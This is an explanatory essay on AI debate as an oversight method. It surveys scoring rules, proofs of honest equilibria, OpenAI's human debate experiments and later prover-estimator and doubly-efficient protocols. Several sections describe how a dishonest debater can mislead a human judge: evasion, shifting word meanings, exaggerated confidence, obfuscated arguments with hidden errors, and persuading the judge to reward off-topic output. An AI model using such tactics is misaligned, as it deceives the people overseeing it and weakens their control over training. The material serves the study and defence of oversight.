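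So far, the traveller has committed to a rule before the debate. Glazer and Rubinstein's *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate* also covers the case where the traveller chooses whatever seems best after hearing both sides. The rule in the table is still part of an equilibrium, but so is a more natural pattern that leads to seven mistakes. Alice quotes the first guidebook in her favour, Bob quotes the next one in his, and the traveller assumes that any guidebook Bob skipped supports Alice. If only guidebooks A and B support Bali, Alice quotes A and Bob quotes C. The traveller correctly concludes that B supports Bali, counts two against one, and wrongly chooses Bali. The accuracy of the same debate can therefore depend on which equilibrium the participants reach.

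*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when a decision-maker can trust interested parties who can withhold information but can't lie. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows what kind of information a party holds can assume the worst about anything it leaves out, so even a single party has to reveal everything. If the decision-maker is less sophisticated, competition between parties doesn't generally make up for it, but it can if their interests are sufficiently opposed. Debate between AI systems is zero-sum, so the debaters' interests are completely opposed. However, the two-turn flight debate shows that opposed interests don't help if the debaters have no time to reveal what matters.

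### Can a scoring rule make liars give up?

The debaters in these models can't state false facts, but an AI debater arguing in ordinary language can, and it can also make convincing but wrong arguments. Abram Demski (2020), in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, looked for the weakest assumption under which debate would still work. He began with a conjecture by Stuart Armstrong that if an outcome would violate a person's values, someone could explain to that person why. Demski calls such an explanation a "defeater". A trained system might also invent convincing objections to good proposals, so he assumes that every bad argument has a defeater, including every bad defeater.

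Under Demski's rules, unlike those of ordinary debate, the judge scores each turn separately. If the judge decides that a new argument would defeat the previous one if left unanswered, the speaker gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing scores 0. The debate ends at random or when nobody has more to say.

In his example, a person asks what to do with a $100 bill. One system suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking doughnuts to work. This convinces the judge, so the first system loses 2 points and the second gains 1. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat doughnuts. This also convinces the judge, and the second system concedes, so both finish with −1.

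The unequal penalty is meant to stop a beaten debater from continuing with bad arguments. Suppose Bob has no honest arguments left, only a bad one that will convince the judge at first. With probability *p* the debate ends before Alice can answer, and otherwise she refutes him. If he lost 1 point for being refuted, his expected score would be 1 − (1 − *p*) = *p*, which is always better than the 0 he gets for conceding. With a penalty of 2, his expected score is 1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is negative if *p* is less than one half, so he should concede unless the debate is likely to end before Alice can answer.

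This calculation holds only if Alice finds the refutation. If she can't, or if Bob can then defeat her refutation with another bad argument, the penalty discourages honesty. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied to Demski that the first debater could open with a lie and the second might concede, because telling the truth would risk losing 2 points. In a zero-sum debate, the second debater would at least have a reason to object. Kovařík had earlier warned that any departure from zero-sum scoring could give debaters a reason to overlook each other's flaws.

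### Shah's proof and the length of the debate

Shah argued that ordinary zero-sum scoring already gives an honest equilibrium. A dishonest debater may keep arguing in the hope of winning, but this doesn't mean that it will win. His proof assumes that the correct answer has a finite tree of supporting claims. The judge can check the claims at the ends of the branches directly. Further up, the judge can check that a claim follows from the claims below it, and never approves a false claim if those below it are true. The honest debater goes first and the debate can be as long as necessary:

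1. The honest debater gives the correct answer and the claims that directly support it.
2. The opponent either concedes or disputes one of these claims.
3. The honest debater supports the disputed claim with the claims one level below it.
4. They repeat this until they reach a claim that the judge can check, which happens because the tree is finite. The claim is true, so the honest debater wins.

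No strategy can do better than always winning, so honesty is an equilibrium strategy for the first debater. If both debaters answer at the same time, an honest debater has at least an even chance of winning, which is the most either side can guarantee in a symmetric zero-sum game.

The proof shows that an honest equilibrium exists, but not that it is the only one. The second debater, for example, has little reason to be honest, because it loses whether it concedes or lies. Shah thought this acceptable, since a developer could use the first debater's answers. He said that for honesty to be the only equilibrium, every line of argument must end before the debate does, so that the honest debater always gets the last word. If some lines of argument can go on forever, a dishonest strategy may sometimes do equally well. And if every argument has a convincing rebuttal, no scoring rule can make honesty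 the only equilibrium, because nothing in the game distinguishes honest arguments from dishonest ones.

Demski accepted the proof but noticed that it requires the opponent to dispute one of the honest debater's claims. Suppose the judge can't add 2 and 2, and the honest debater breaks the sum into simpler ones. The opponent ignores these and argues that the answer is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. To support 2 + 3 = 6, it can claim that 2 + 4 is 7, and so on without end. Each step follows from the next, but the chain never reaches a claim that the judge can check. Shah preferred rules that make each debater attack the other's argument. He added that a debate could explore both arguments in parallel with twice the resources.

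A length limit weakens the proof because the debaters may run out of turns before they reach a claim the judge can check. Shah said that the proof would then need every correct answer to have a tree no deeper than the limit, and that this is presumably false. Another participant replied that the limit does no harm when some answer has a short enough tree, since that answer will beat any that needs a longer one. The limit is a problem when the debaters know the right answer but no argument for it fits. The participant suggested having each debater commit to a whole tree at the start, so that the opponent could attack its weakest point directly. But this works only for debaters with unlimited computing power, because real ones may face obfuscated arguments, whose errors neither side can locate.

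A commenter on Demski's post doubted that longer debates would be enough, because explaining what is wrong with a misleading argument often takes longer than making it. The commenter imagined someone with a popular-science knowledge of quantum mechanics who spends a week with two superintelligent systems and then takes an exam. One system tries to help the person pass and the other tries to make them fail, but the person doesn't know which is which. The commenter expected the person to do badly, because they would have learned a mixture of truths and subtle falsehoods.

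By the end of the exchange, each researcher had conceded a point. Demski wrote that his scoring rule would help only under "pretty weird assumptions under which debate looks pretty doomed overall." Shah withdrew his claim that Demski's assumption guarantees a tree of supporting claims for every correct answer. Demski had asked him to imagine that Plato ate fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates. If someone asked what Plato ate that day, "fish" would be the correct answer, but nobody could support it. Shah replied that the honest answer would be that the question can't be settled.

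Demski and Shah still disagreed about which hope is more realistic. Demski thought it safest to assume that a clever enough debater could find a convincing reply to anything, including the truth. In that case, equilibrium arguments can't show that debate favours honesty, and debate has to rely on true objections being easier to find during training than false ones. Shah agreed that one could argue for debate this way, but Demski admitted that it would be hard to become confident in the assumption about training.

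### Would a human judge reward an answer to the question?

Shah's proof depends on a judge who rewards correct answers. Joe Collman argues in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* that strong debaters could persuade a human judge to reward something else. Suppose the question is "What is 2 + 2?" Alice answers "4". Bob describes a practical way to reduce the risk of human extinction and argues that the world will be better off if the judge rewards such output. A judge who cares about consequences may decide that naming Bob the winner does more good than following the instructions.

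Bob could say "4" and then describe his plan. But if answers have a maximum length, every word he uses to answer the question leaves less room for the plan. Collman therefore expects the best output to have little to do with what the judge asked. He was more than 99% confident that this is a problem for optimal play before such judges, but only about 70% confident that it has no trivial fix and that developers can't safely ignore it.

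Collman worries that this would make developers lose control of training even if Bob's plan is a good one, because they could no longer steer the system by choosing its questions. A dishonest debater could also choose whatever subject the judge is most easily misled about, and a grand plan to save the world might be one such subject.

A reader replied that the judge can read and use Bob's plan whoever wins. The reader would name "4" as the correct answer while still being very interested in the plan. Collman had anticipated this objection. He argued that the judge rewards Bob to encourage similar outputs in future, and still has this motive after reading the plan. The motive also remains if developers throw away every output that a human judges, because the reward still affects training.

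The judge might instead reason that following the rules will produce a more useful system in the long run. Collman considers this plausible, but expects it to prevail only when the alternative isn't much more valuable than a direct answer. He also doubts that a strict rule-follower would be a good judge, because a debater might talk them out of the rules, and because we may not want answers based on such inflexible values. Restricting the debaters to a fixed set of answers would solve the problem in practice, but would limit what people can ask. Collman also expects less trouble if each judge sees only one small step of a debate, without the debater's full case for breaking the rules.

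Collman offers an argument but no experiment. Most tests of debate would probably not reveal the behaviour he describes, because the experimenters assign the debaters two fixed answers.

### If both sides give the same answer

Wei Dai, the reader who had objected to the passport example, also asked Irving and colleagues what a debate would look like if both sides honestly gave the same answer. Irving replied that the rest of the game doesn't matter once both debaters have given the true answer. He thought the more important questions were what happens when they are close to that point, and whether agreement is attractive in itself, so that debaters would want to give the same answer even if it were slightly wrong.

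Agreement between the debaters doesn't guarantee that their answer is right. In the flight debate with two turns each, both answer 0.1 because that is all they can get the judge to believe.

When the debaters agree, neither can win, so training also gets no signal. In the discussion of *How should AI debate be judged?* (Demski, 2020), Shah suggested drawing new answers or moving on to another question. If the debaters agree almost every time, he said, training is probably finished. Demski objected that two copies of the same model may agree early in training, before their answers are good. Shah then proposed rewarding the debaters for giving different answers at first, and gradually removing this bonus. Kovařík suggested counting agreement as a draw, which he thought would give a poor training signal but might lead to better equilibria.

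Demski preferred a proposal by Scott Garrabrant in which the debaters defend answers to two unrelated questions, and the judge decides which debater made the better case. Each debater still has a reason to look for flaws in the other's argument, and both can tell the truth without producing a tie. However, the systems learn to defend claims they are given and never practise choosing an answer. To get an answer, a user would have to ask the system to defend a claim such as "You will convince me that the best answer is the first one you mention."

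## What if a false argument has a flaw that nobody can find?

Demski assumed that every bad argument has a convincing explanation of what is wrong with it. Such an explanation helps the honest debater only if the debater can find it. A team at OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019 and 2020, when it tested debate using people instead of AI systems.

*Writeup*, an early 2020 report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the search for debate rules that would let people who knew little physics get correct answers from people who knew a lot.

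### Debating physics puzzles

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a good grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One puzzle is to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse answer and tried to mislead the judge. The judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time because it was looking for rules that gave honesty a clear, systematic advantage.

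The judges had to be careful readers who didn't already know the subject. The team eventually accepted only people who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

In the first debates, the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked. This format didn't work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate and could question the debaters. The team then repeatedly ran debates, worked out how the dishonest side was getting away with it, and changed the rules. Beth Barnes, one of the lead researchers, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this. The work is more useful as a catalogue of dishonest tactics than as a measurement of how often honesty wins.

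### Tactics that new rules could counter

Dishonest debaters were evasive at first. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a question in return. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered.

The team therefore divided the debate into rounds. In each round, both debaters support their positions with two to four short claims, then object to each other's claims. The next round deals with just one of the disputed objections. Whoever wins the final round, which should be about something small and specific, wins the debate.

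Dishonest debaters could still shift the meaning of their words between rounds. Suppose Alice, who is dishonest, argues that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, so it displaces more water and the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water than before, but the air bubble no longer displaces any, so the tub need not overflow. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, the total displacement doesn't increase. Alice can use one meaning when Bob attacks the first half of her argument and the other when he attacks the second half. Bob has 250 characters to explain this to someone who doesn't know physics, and Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations didn't work reliably.

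Their remedy was *cross-examination*, which works as follows:

1. When Alice makes her argument, the system saves a copy of her.
2. Bob asks the copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy doesn't know which half of the argument Bob will attack, so it can't pick the convenient meaning.
3. If the copy says "only the ice", Bob attacks the step from displacement to overflowing. If it says "the ice and the air", he attacks the claim that displacement increases.
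4. If the copy gives different answers when Bob repeats the question, he shows the judge the contradiction.

Nobody can copy a person, so the team needed substitutes for copying when the debaters were human. In one, whenever Alice's answer surprised Bob, the debaters went back to the original statement and replayed the debate from there. In another, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement answered for Alice.

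Alice could also make several true claims that together suggested the wrong answer, leaving Bob with no false claim to attack. The team added a question to every round about which answer is better, given everything the debaters have said in that round. Bob can choose this question as the topic of the next round and explain why Alice's claims are misleading.

Some statements are also not clearly true or false. "The king of France is bald" is the standard example, since France has no king. The team stopped asking judges whether claims were true and instead asked which of two answers was better. This also helps a debater who is unsure, because "probably this, but possibly that" can beat a confident answer if the debater shows that the confidence is unjustified.

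However, Barnes told AXRP that a debate about which answer is better can turn into one about what the judge ought to do, the problem Collman described. She recalled a team in American policy debating that argued that favouring its answer would make policy debate more fun and so benefit students.

The debate might never end if Alice kept steering it back to the same point, so the team made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. Bob can recover the points he gave up by finding a real error and winning, but Alice can't recover hers if Bob's argument contains no error.

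Exaggerated confidence was the other problem. Suppose the honest estimate is that a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and Alice says 99.99%. Her estimate will look better than the honest one whenever the claim is true, so she will win 98% of the time. The team replaced wins with a logarithmic score, which compares the probabilities that the debaters assigned to the actual outcome. Alice then gains about 0.02 points if the claim is true and loses about 5.3 if it is false, so exaggerating loses her about 0.09 points on average.

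### An error that neither debater can locate

Barnes came across a tactic that none of these rules could stop while she was playing both sides of a debate about two water pipes. She believed that, ignoring friction, both pipes had to squirt water equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue for the wrong answer:

1. According to Bernoulli's principle, water has a lower pressure where it flows faster.
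2. Applying this to the pipes suggests that the pressure is higher in one than in the other.
3. Higher pressure makes water squirt further.
4. Therefore one pipe squirts further than the other.

As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but she couldn't point to the flaw. She might have won by appealing to the impossibility of perpetual motion, a simpler and perhaps more convincing argument. But the judge would then have had to compare the overall strength of two arguments, whereas debate is meant to reduce a dispute to one small claim that the judge can check.

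In their December 2020 post *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion that contains an error neither debater can locate. Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, one of which is false, and the conclusion depends on all of them. Bob knows that the conclusion is false, but every step looks equally plausible to him. If he challenges one at random, he has a 1% chance of finding the error. Otherwise, the judge checks a correct step and Alice wins. Even if Bob could challenge ten different steps, he would miss the error 90% of the time.

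Repeatedly halving the dispute doesn't help either. In the debate about counting primes, Bob always knew which half of Alice's count was wrong. If he has to guess, he has an even chance of picking the wrong half at each step. With 128 claims and one error, he needs seven correct guesses in a row, which has a 1 in 128 chance of happening.

Barnes and colleagues describe a similar counting debate in which the debaters can count short ranges exactly but can only estimate most longer ones. Both debaters know the true total for the whole range, and Alice claims 8 more than that. At each split, she estimates the count for each half and raises both estimates a little so that they sum to her total. Bob can only estimate too, so he can't tell which half is wrong. Her expected error shrinks from 8 to 4, then 2, then 1. By the time the ranges are short enough to count, her claim about the one in dispute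 will probably be true.

Alice can construct an obfuscated argument without knowing where its error is. To defend a false conclusion, she picks a statement that, as far as either debater knows, is as likely to be true as false. Call this statement A. She then makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, so is my conclusion.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second counts as true, because in logic an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Bob would have to know whether A is true to know which claim to attack. Alice can then split both claims in the same way, using new statements, to get four claims, one of which is false. After seven rounds of splitting, she has 128 claims, only one of which is false.

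For example, RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from cryptography with two very large prime factors that nobody has found. Alice claims that it has no prime factors. To support this, she picks a number *X* and claims that no prime factor is smaller than *X* and none is larger. At least one of these claims must be false, but if Bob could always tell which, he could find the factors.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular argument would defeat debate. Bob could give a proof that the number isn't prime and explain to the judge that checking the proof is much easier than finding factors. Alice should be able to find any mistake in his proof, whereas Bob can't be expected to find the factors.

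In less technical subjects, Alice picks a sub-claim that an honest debater could plausibly make. It should probably be true if her answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the sub-claim is true and that it supports her answer, then defends both points in the same way. Barnes and Christiano built such arguments for puzzles about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They could see no way to find the mistake except by going through every claim.

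### Why the judge can't rely on a simple rule

If an argument wins whenever the opponent can't refute it, Alice wins with her 100 steps. The judge could instead reject any long argument when the opponent says that it contains an error somewhere. But then a dishonest Bob could defeat a true claim with a long justification by saying the same thing. The two situations look almost identical to the judge:

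| | Alice's conclusion is false | Alice's conclusion is true |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's case | 100 plausible steps | 100 plausible steps |
| Bob's reply | "There is an error, but I can't find it" | "There is an error, but I can't find it" |
| Result of checking a random step | Correct 99 times in 100 | Always correct |

The judge can reliably tell a sound argument from one with a hidden flaw only by checking most of the steps. If there is time for that, the debate is unnecessary, because the debaters could write out their arguments in full and a model trained to imitate a human judge could check them.

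Declaring a draw doesn't solve the problem either. Buhl and colleagues say a dishonest debater can use obfuscated arguments to force a draw under the usual rules. Barnes told AXRP that her team was as worried about forced draws as about dishonest debaters winning, because debate would be unusable if it kept ending in draws.

Honest arguments in the physics debates were long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out about 30 claims for one honest answer, and these covered less than half of the argument. When the debaters gave probabilities for the final claims, their largest disagreement was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in a claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

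Under Irving and colleagues' rule, a debater wins by exposing one flaw in the other side's argument. This helps an honest debater only if it knows where the flaw is. Knowing that the conclusion is false isn't enough, because the judge has only the debater's word for it, and a dishonest debater would say the same about a true conclusion.

A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that the honest debater should start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated, and one of the post's two writers agreed that this was the obvious next step. But the honest debater's suspicion might rest on experience that it can't put into an argument. A physicist who has solved many problems, for example, may feel that working with energy will be cleaner than adding up forces, without being able to prove it. The opponent can claim that its own experience suggests the opposite.

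An AI may know things in a similar way, through a rule of thumb that worked on its training data. In principle, it could claim that the rule worked on the first half of the data and on the second half, and let the opponent challenge either claim. Barnes said on AXRP that this is unrealistic, because a reasonably efficient system won't remember how well the rule did on each example.

Barnes and Christiano think that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they can't write out a step-by-step argument that would justify this confidence to a layperson. Experts use concepts that shorten their reasoning, and without these concepts the argument can be so long that even the expert can't find a mistake in it. An honest debater may therefore have to give an argument that looks nothing like its real reasons for believing the answer, so judges can't treat such a mismatch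 as a sign of dishonesty.

### Which arguments can a judge still trust?

Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their whole arguments in advance, so that each could check the other's for unsupported statements. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write out. Debaters limited to polynomial time can then settle only problems in MA, a complexity class similar to NP in which the judge may also use random numbers to check a proof. Irving and colleagues had hoped for PSPACE. Cross-examination had raised this to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long, but again only for debaters with unlimited computing power.

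A long argument can be trustworthy if it would take many errors to overturn its conclusion. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim we would accept if most of the published papers on a subject were correct and supported it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding an error, and checking a few more makes it likely that he will. But if Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, a single error is enough to overturn her conclusion, and Bob may have to check all 50 to find it.

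Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are either this robust or short enough to search. Later researchers have designed protocols that limit how fragile an argument can be.

### How common are obfuscated arguments?

Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best play in a debate may take too much computing power for any real debater. Barnes and Christiano added that people arguing in ordinary language can often create such a situation on purpose, in a way that is hard to tell from honest play. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had studied. They also mention incorrect mathematical proofs that people believed for years.

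The evidence that obfuscated arguments would be common in practice is fairly weak. Barnes told AXRP that the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can make such arguments. The researchers had come up with several, looked them over and concluded that a person could get good at making them with practice. She said this shouldn't necessarily convince other people, but she was pessimistic and thought the problem made debate much less powerful than the team had hoped.

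A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the arguments, and one of the researchers replied that they hadn't tested this systematically. The researcher added that AI systems might be better at the tactic than people. It's also unclear how much the tactic helps in debates without a fixed structure, where a dishonest debater can be evasive instead. Another reader doubted that debate could settle most real disagreements even without hidden errors, because people's wrong beliefs tend to support one another.

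Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, take the problem more seriously. They write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in earlier work, which suggests to them that training is likely to lead to it in some settings. That work is Barnes and Christiano's, so this isn't independent evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also lists obfuscated arguments among the unsolved problems of debate.

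In June 2025, Barnes commented on the protocol that Brown-Cohen and his co-authors had designed to avoid the problem of obfuscated arguments. She was impressed by the mathematics, but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She hoped to see more experiments on making debate work in practice.

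## Which rules let an honest debater with limited computing power win?

Theorem 1 guarantees the honest debater a winning move at every turn, but finding it may take more computing power than any real system has. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the result of a calculation that uses only 100 bits of memory. The calculation can run for up to 2^100 (about 10^30) steps before it repeats itself. If they settle the dispute by halving, Alice has to state what the memory contains at the halfway point. At a billion steps per second, an honest Alice would need about 20 trillion years to compute this. A dishonest Alice can write down any 100 bits immediately, and an honest Bob would need just as long to find which half contains the error.

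In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) looked for rules that would keep the honest debater's work manageable, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

### Human judgment as an oracle

In the 2018 theorem, the judge is a computer program. A real judge is a person, and nobody can write a person's judgment as code. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore model human judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that answers any yes-or-no question in one step. For a question *u*, *O*(*u*) is 1 if a person would answer yes and 0 if no. The debaters and the judge can see the answers but not the reasoning behind them.

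A person has to answer when the judge consults the oracle, but a debater that consults it predicts the person's answer from what it learned in training. Only the judge's questions take up a person's time, so the researchers want the number of these questions to stay the same however long the argument is.

The black box is also the reason a second debater is useful. In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that a single untrusted system can convince a weak verifier of the answer to any PSPACE problem. But his proof requires access to the calculation's code, and the theorem is false for calculations that consult an arbitrary black box. A weak judge can check such calculations efficiently if two systems compete.

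In the simplest version of the model, the oracle's answer is correct by definition, so the model leaves out judges who make mistakes.

### Writing out every step

Suppose a careful person could reach the right answer by following written instructions for *T* steps, some of which call for human judgment. The debate then works as follows:

1. Alice writes out the result of all *T* steps, including her predictions of what a person would say.
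2. Bob follows the same instructions. He either accepts Alice's work or points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, and asks a person if the step calls for judgment.
4. Bob wins if the step is wrong. Otherwise, Alice wins.

An honest Alice only has to follow the instructions, and an honest Bob only has to follow them and compare his results with hers. Each needs a number of steps proportional to *T* log *T*. For an argument with a million steps, that is about 20 million times some constant. The opponent's computing power makes no difference, because a dishonest Bob can't find an error in correct work, and a dishonest Alice can't reach a false answer without a wrong step that Bob will notice. This is called *doubly-efficient debate* because both the honest debater and the judge can work efficiently.

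People often disagree about matters of judgment, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow the oracle's answers to vary at random. In their example, a researcher wants to review studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn, excluding any with clear methodological flaws. Alice excludes one study and estimates a 3/4 chance that a person would call it flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks a number of people. Alice wins if about three quarters of them call the study flawed, and otherwise Bob wins.

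If Bob doesn't object, the debaters decide the step at random, using Alice's probability. Each contributes a random number, and the rules combine the two so that neither debater can control the result. Alice therefore can't choose a hundred heads in a row. The honest side wins at least 3/5 of these debates, and a developer can get a more reliable verdict by repeating the debate and taking the majority result.

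The number of human answers the judge needs depends on how easily small errors can change the conclusion. Suppose the chance of a "yes" shifts by at most δ on every question. If the chance of the final answer then shifts by less than *K*δ, the judge needs a number of human answers proportional to *K*². For a fixed *K*, this number doesn't grow with *T*, but with the paper's constants, resolving one objection takes about 20 million human answers even if *K* is 1. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and neither version is meant as a practical estimate. If the conclusion depends on all *T* steps, *K* is about as large as *T*, so debate doesn't reduce the number of human answers the judge needs.

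The protocol also works for proposed actions. The researcher could ask whether caffeine improves learning, and Alice would propose a plan for finding out, justify it and carry it out. Bob could then challenge any step of the justification or the work.

Obfuscated arguments don't defeat this protocol, because Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps that Bob can check. But this severely limits what debaters can argue about. A system defending a large piece of software would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any possible criticism in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a very powerful system may be able to solve a problem in a reasonable time even when no argument of reasonable length would let a person verify the answer. Their protocol saves the judge's time, but the debaters still have to go through the entire argument.

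### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Debaters could avoid writing everything out if they could go back to splitting a claim and exploring one part, as in the debate about primes. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues make this possible by changing what Bob has to do. He no longer has to find the false sub-claim, and only has to say how likely each one is to be true:

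1. Alice, the *prover*, says whether the original claim is true. Bob, the *estimator*, gives a probability that it is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims and says how they depend on one another. For example, he may say that exactly one of them is false.
4. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
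5. The debaters split that sub-claim in the same way, and continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

Alice's score in each round depends on the difference between Bob's probability for the current claim and the probability that follows from his estimates for its parts. She gains in proportion to the difference if she predicted its direction correctly, and loses the same amount if she predicted the wrong direction. In the last round, her score depends instead on the difference between Bob's estimate and a person's answer. Bob's score is always the negative of Alice's.

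For example, suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument for a false conclusion, using 100 sub-claims, all of which must be true for the argument to hold. One is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob knows the conclusion is false, so he gives it a probability of 0. He says that exactly one sub-claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a 99% probability of being true. These estimates are consistent with each other.

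Alice now has to bet against one of these estimates. Suppose she says that 99% is too low for a sub-claim that a person can judge directly. She gains 0.01 if the sub-claim is true, which happens 99 times in 100, and loses 0.99 if it is false. On average she gains nothing, and the same holds if she says that 99% is too high. In earlier debates that split claims into parts, the dishonest side won if neither debater could locate the flaw. Here, Alice has to find a mistake in Bob's probabilities, so she is at a disadvantage if she can't locate one.

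Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob to someone reviewing a large change to a program. The reviewer may not be able to find a bug but can often see where bugs are likely and ask for tests. If Alice's tests cover the program well, Bob can be confident that the program works without being certain about any single test.

The rules must also let an honest Alice beat a dishonest Bob. Suppose Bob gives a true claim a low probability. If he keeps giving inaccurate estimates, a person's answer in the last round will show that he is wrong. If he switches to accurate estimates before then, they will contradict his earlier ones. Alice can gain either way by always choosing the sub-claim for which Bob's estimate is furthest from the truth.

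Alice may have lost points before she catches her opponent, so the stakes grow by a factor ρ in each round. With ρ = 4 and three levels of sub-claims, Alice's opening answer is worth 1/256 of a point, and the rounds that follow are worth up to 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. An honest Alice can then guarantee herself an average of at least 1/256 of a point if she knows the answer to every sub-claim and her argument is *stable*.

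### When an argument is stable

An honest Alice can lose if her argument is fragile. Suppose a true conclusion depends on 100 sub-claims, all of them true. Bob says that the conclusion is false, and then that exactly one sub-claim is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, but his probability for each sub-claim is only one percentage point off, so Alice has little to gain by challenging him.

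An honest Bob gave the same reply to the obfuscated argument. Because the debaters may not be able to tell the two situations apart, Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose rules that reject the argument in both.

They call a split into sub-claims *ρ-stable* if, whenever each sub-claim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. This must hold however the errors depend on one another, so that small errors in the parts cause only limited errors in the whole. An argument with 100 essential steps is only 100-stable. If exactly one step, chosen at random, is wrong each time, each step has just a 1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion always fails. By contrast, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this is 4-stable.

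The original version of the protocol, published in June 2025, defined stability differently, which caused an error in its main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, and became co-authors of the revised paper of July 2026.

Only an honest Alice needs a stable argument. If hers is unstable, the protocol may fail to reward her true answer. But an unstable argument doesn't help her defend a falsehood, because Bob can still keep her reward close to zero.

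### What the equilibrium guarantees

The formal guarantee uses a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, then chooses the best response to it. The leader picks the strategy that does best given that response. For example, one ice-cream seller might have to build a permanent stall before a rival decides where to park a van.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if suitable arguments are almost always available, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly in every equilibrium where she leads and Bob follows. Kovařík and Carey had asked for a game in which every equilibrium leads to a correct answer. This theorem comes close, but it covers only this kind of equilibrium and holds only on average over questions.

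"Almost always" means that at most a fraction ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of questions may lack a stable argument, where *d* is the number of levels. The same limit applies to questions where Alice doesn't know the answers to her own sub-claims. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a guarantee of 95% accuracy requires each kind of failure to affect at most one question in 25,600. If suitable arguments are missing more often, Alice's average reward falls, so developers could detect the problem by monitoring her reward.

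Bob has to be the follower because his winning strategy depends on Alice's. The proof starts with a Bob who knows nothing, then repeatedly adjusts his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. After a limited number of adjustments, she no longer can. But each adjustment requires knowing the truth, so nobody could do this on hard questions. The proof shows only that a good enough Bob exists, and training would have to find him.

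The paper describes Bob's computing power as comparable to Alice's, but this holds only if she splits claims into a few sub-claims at a time. The bound on Bob's work grows with 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of sub-claims. This factor is about 33,000 for five sub-claims and about 10^89 for 99. Bob might need less computing power in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Bob also needs to know roughly what Alice knows. When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explained the protocol online in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a reader asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving replied that the two debaters should be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob might also need to see Alice's reasoning. He said that if Alice is much stronger or very different, she may be able to make arguments Bob can't handle.

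Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice during training. Alice then learns from debates in which Bob is playing close to his best response.

### Checking a few papers out of 99

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li and colleagues present a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Bob doesn't have to estimate whether any sub-claim is true. He only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims:

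1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in these answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses immediately.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that he works out from the structure of the argument.
4. The debaters repeat this for *d* levels. A person then checks the last claim, and Alice wins if her answer was right.

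In the example of the 99 published papers, Alice claims that a majority support her conclusion. The number she counts on her side determines how easily Bob can catch a lie:

| Papers that Alice says support her | Fewest she must be wrong about if her claim is false | Chance that one random check finds an error | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
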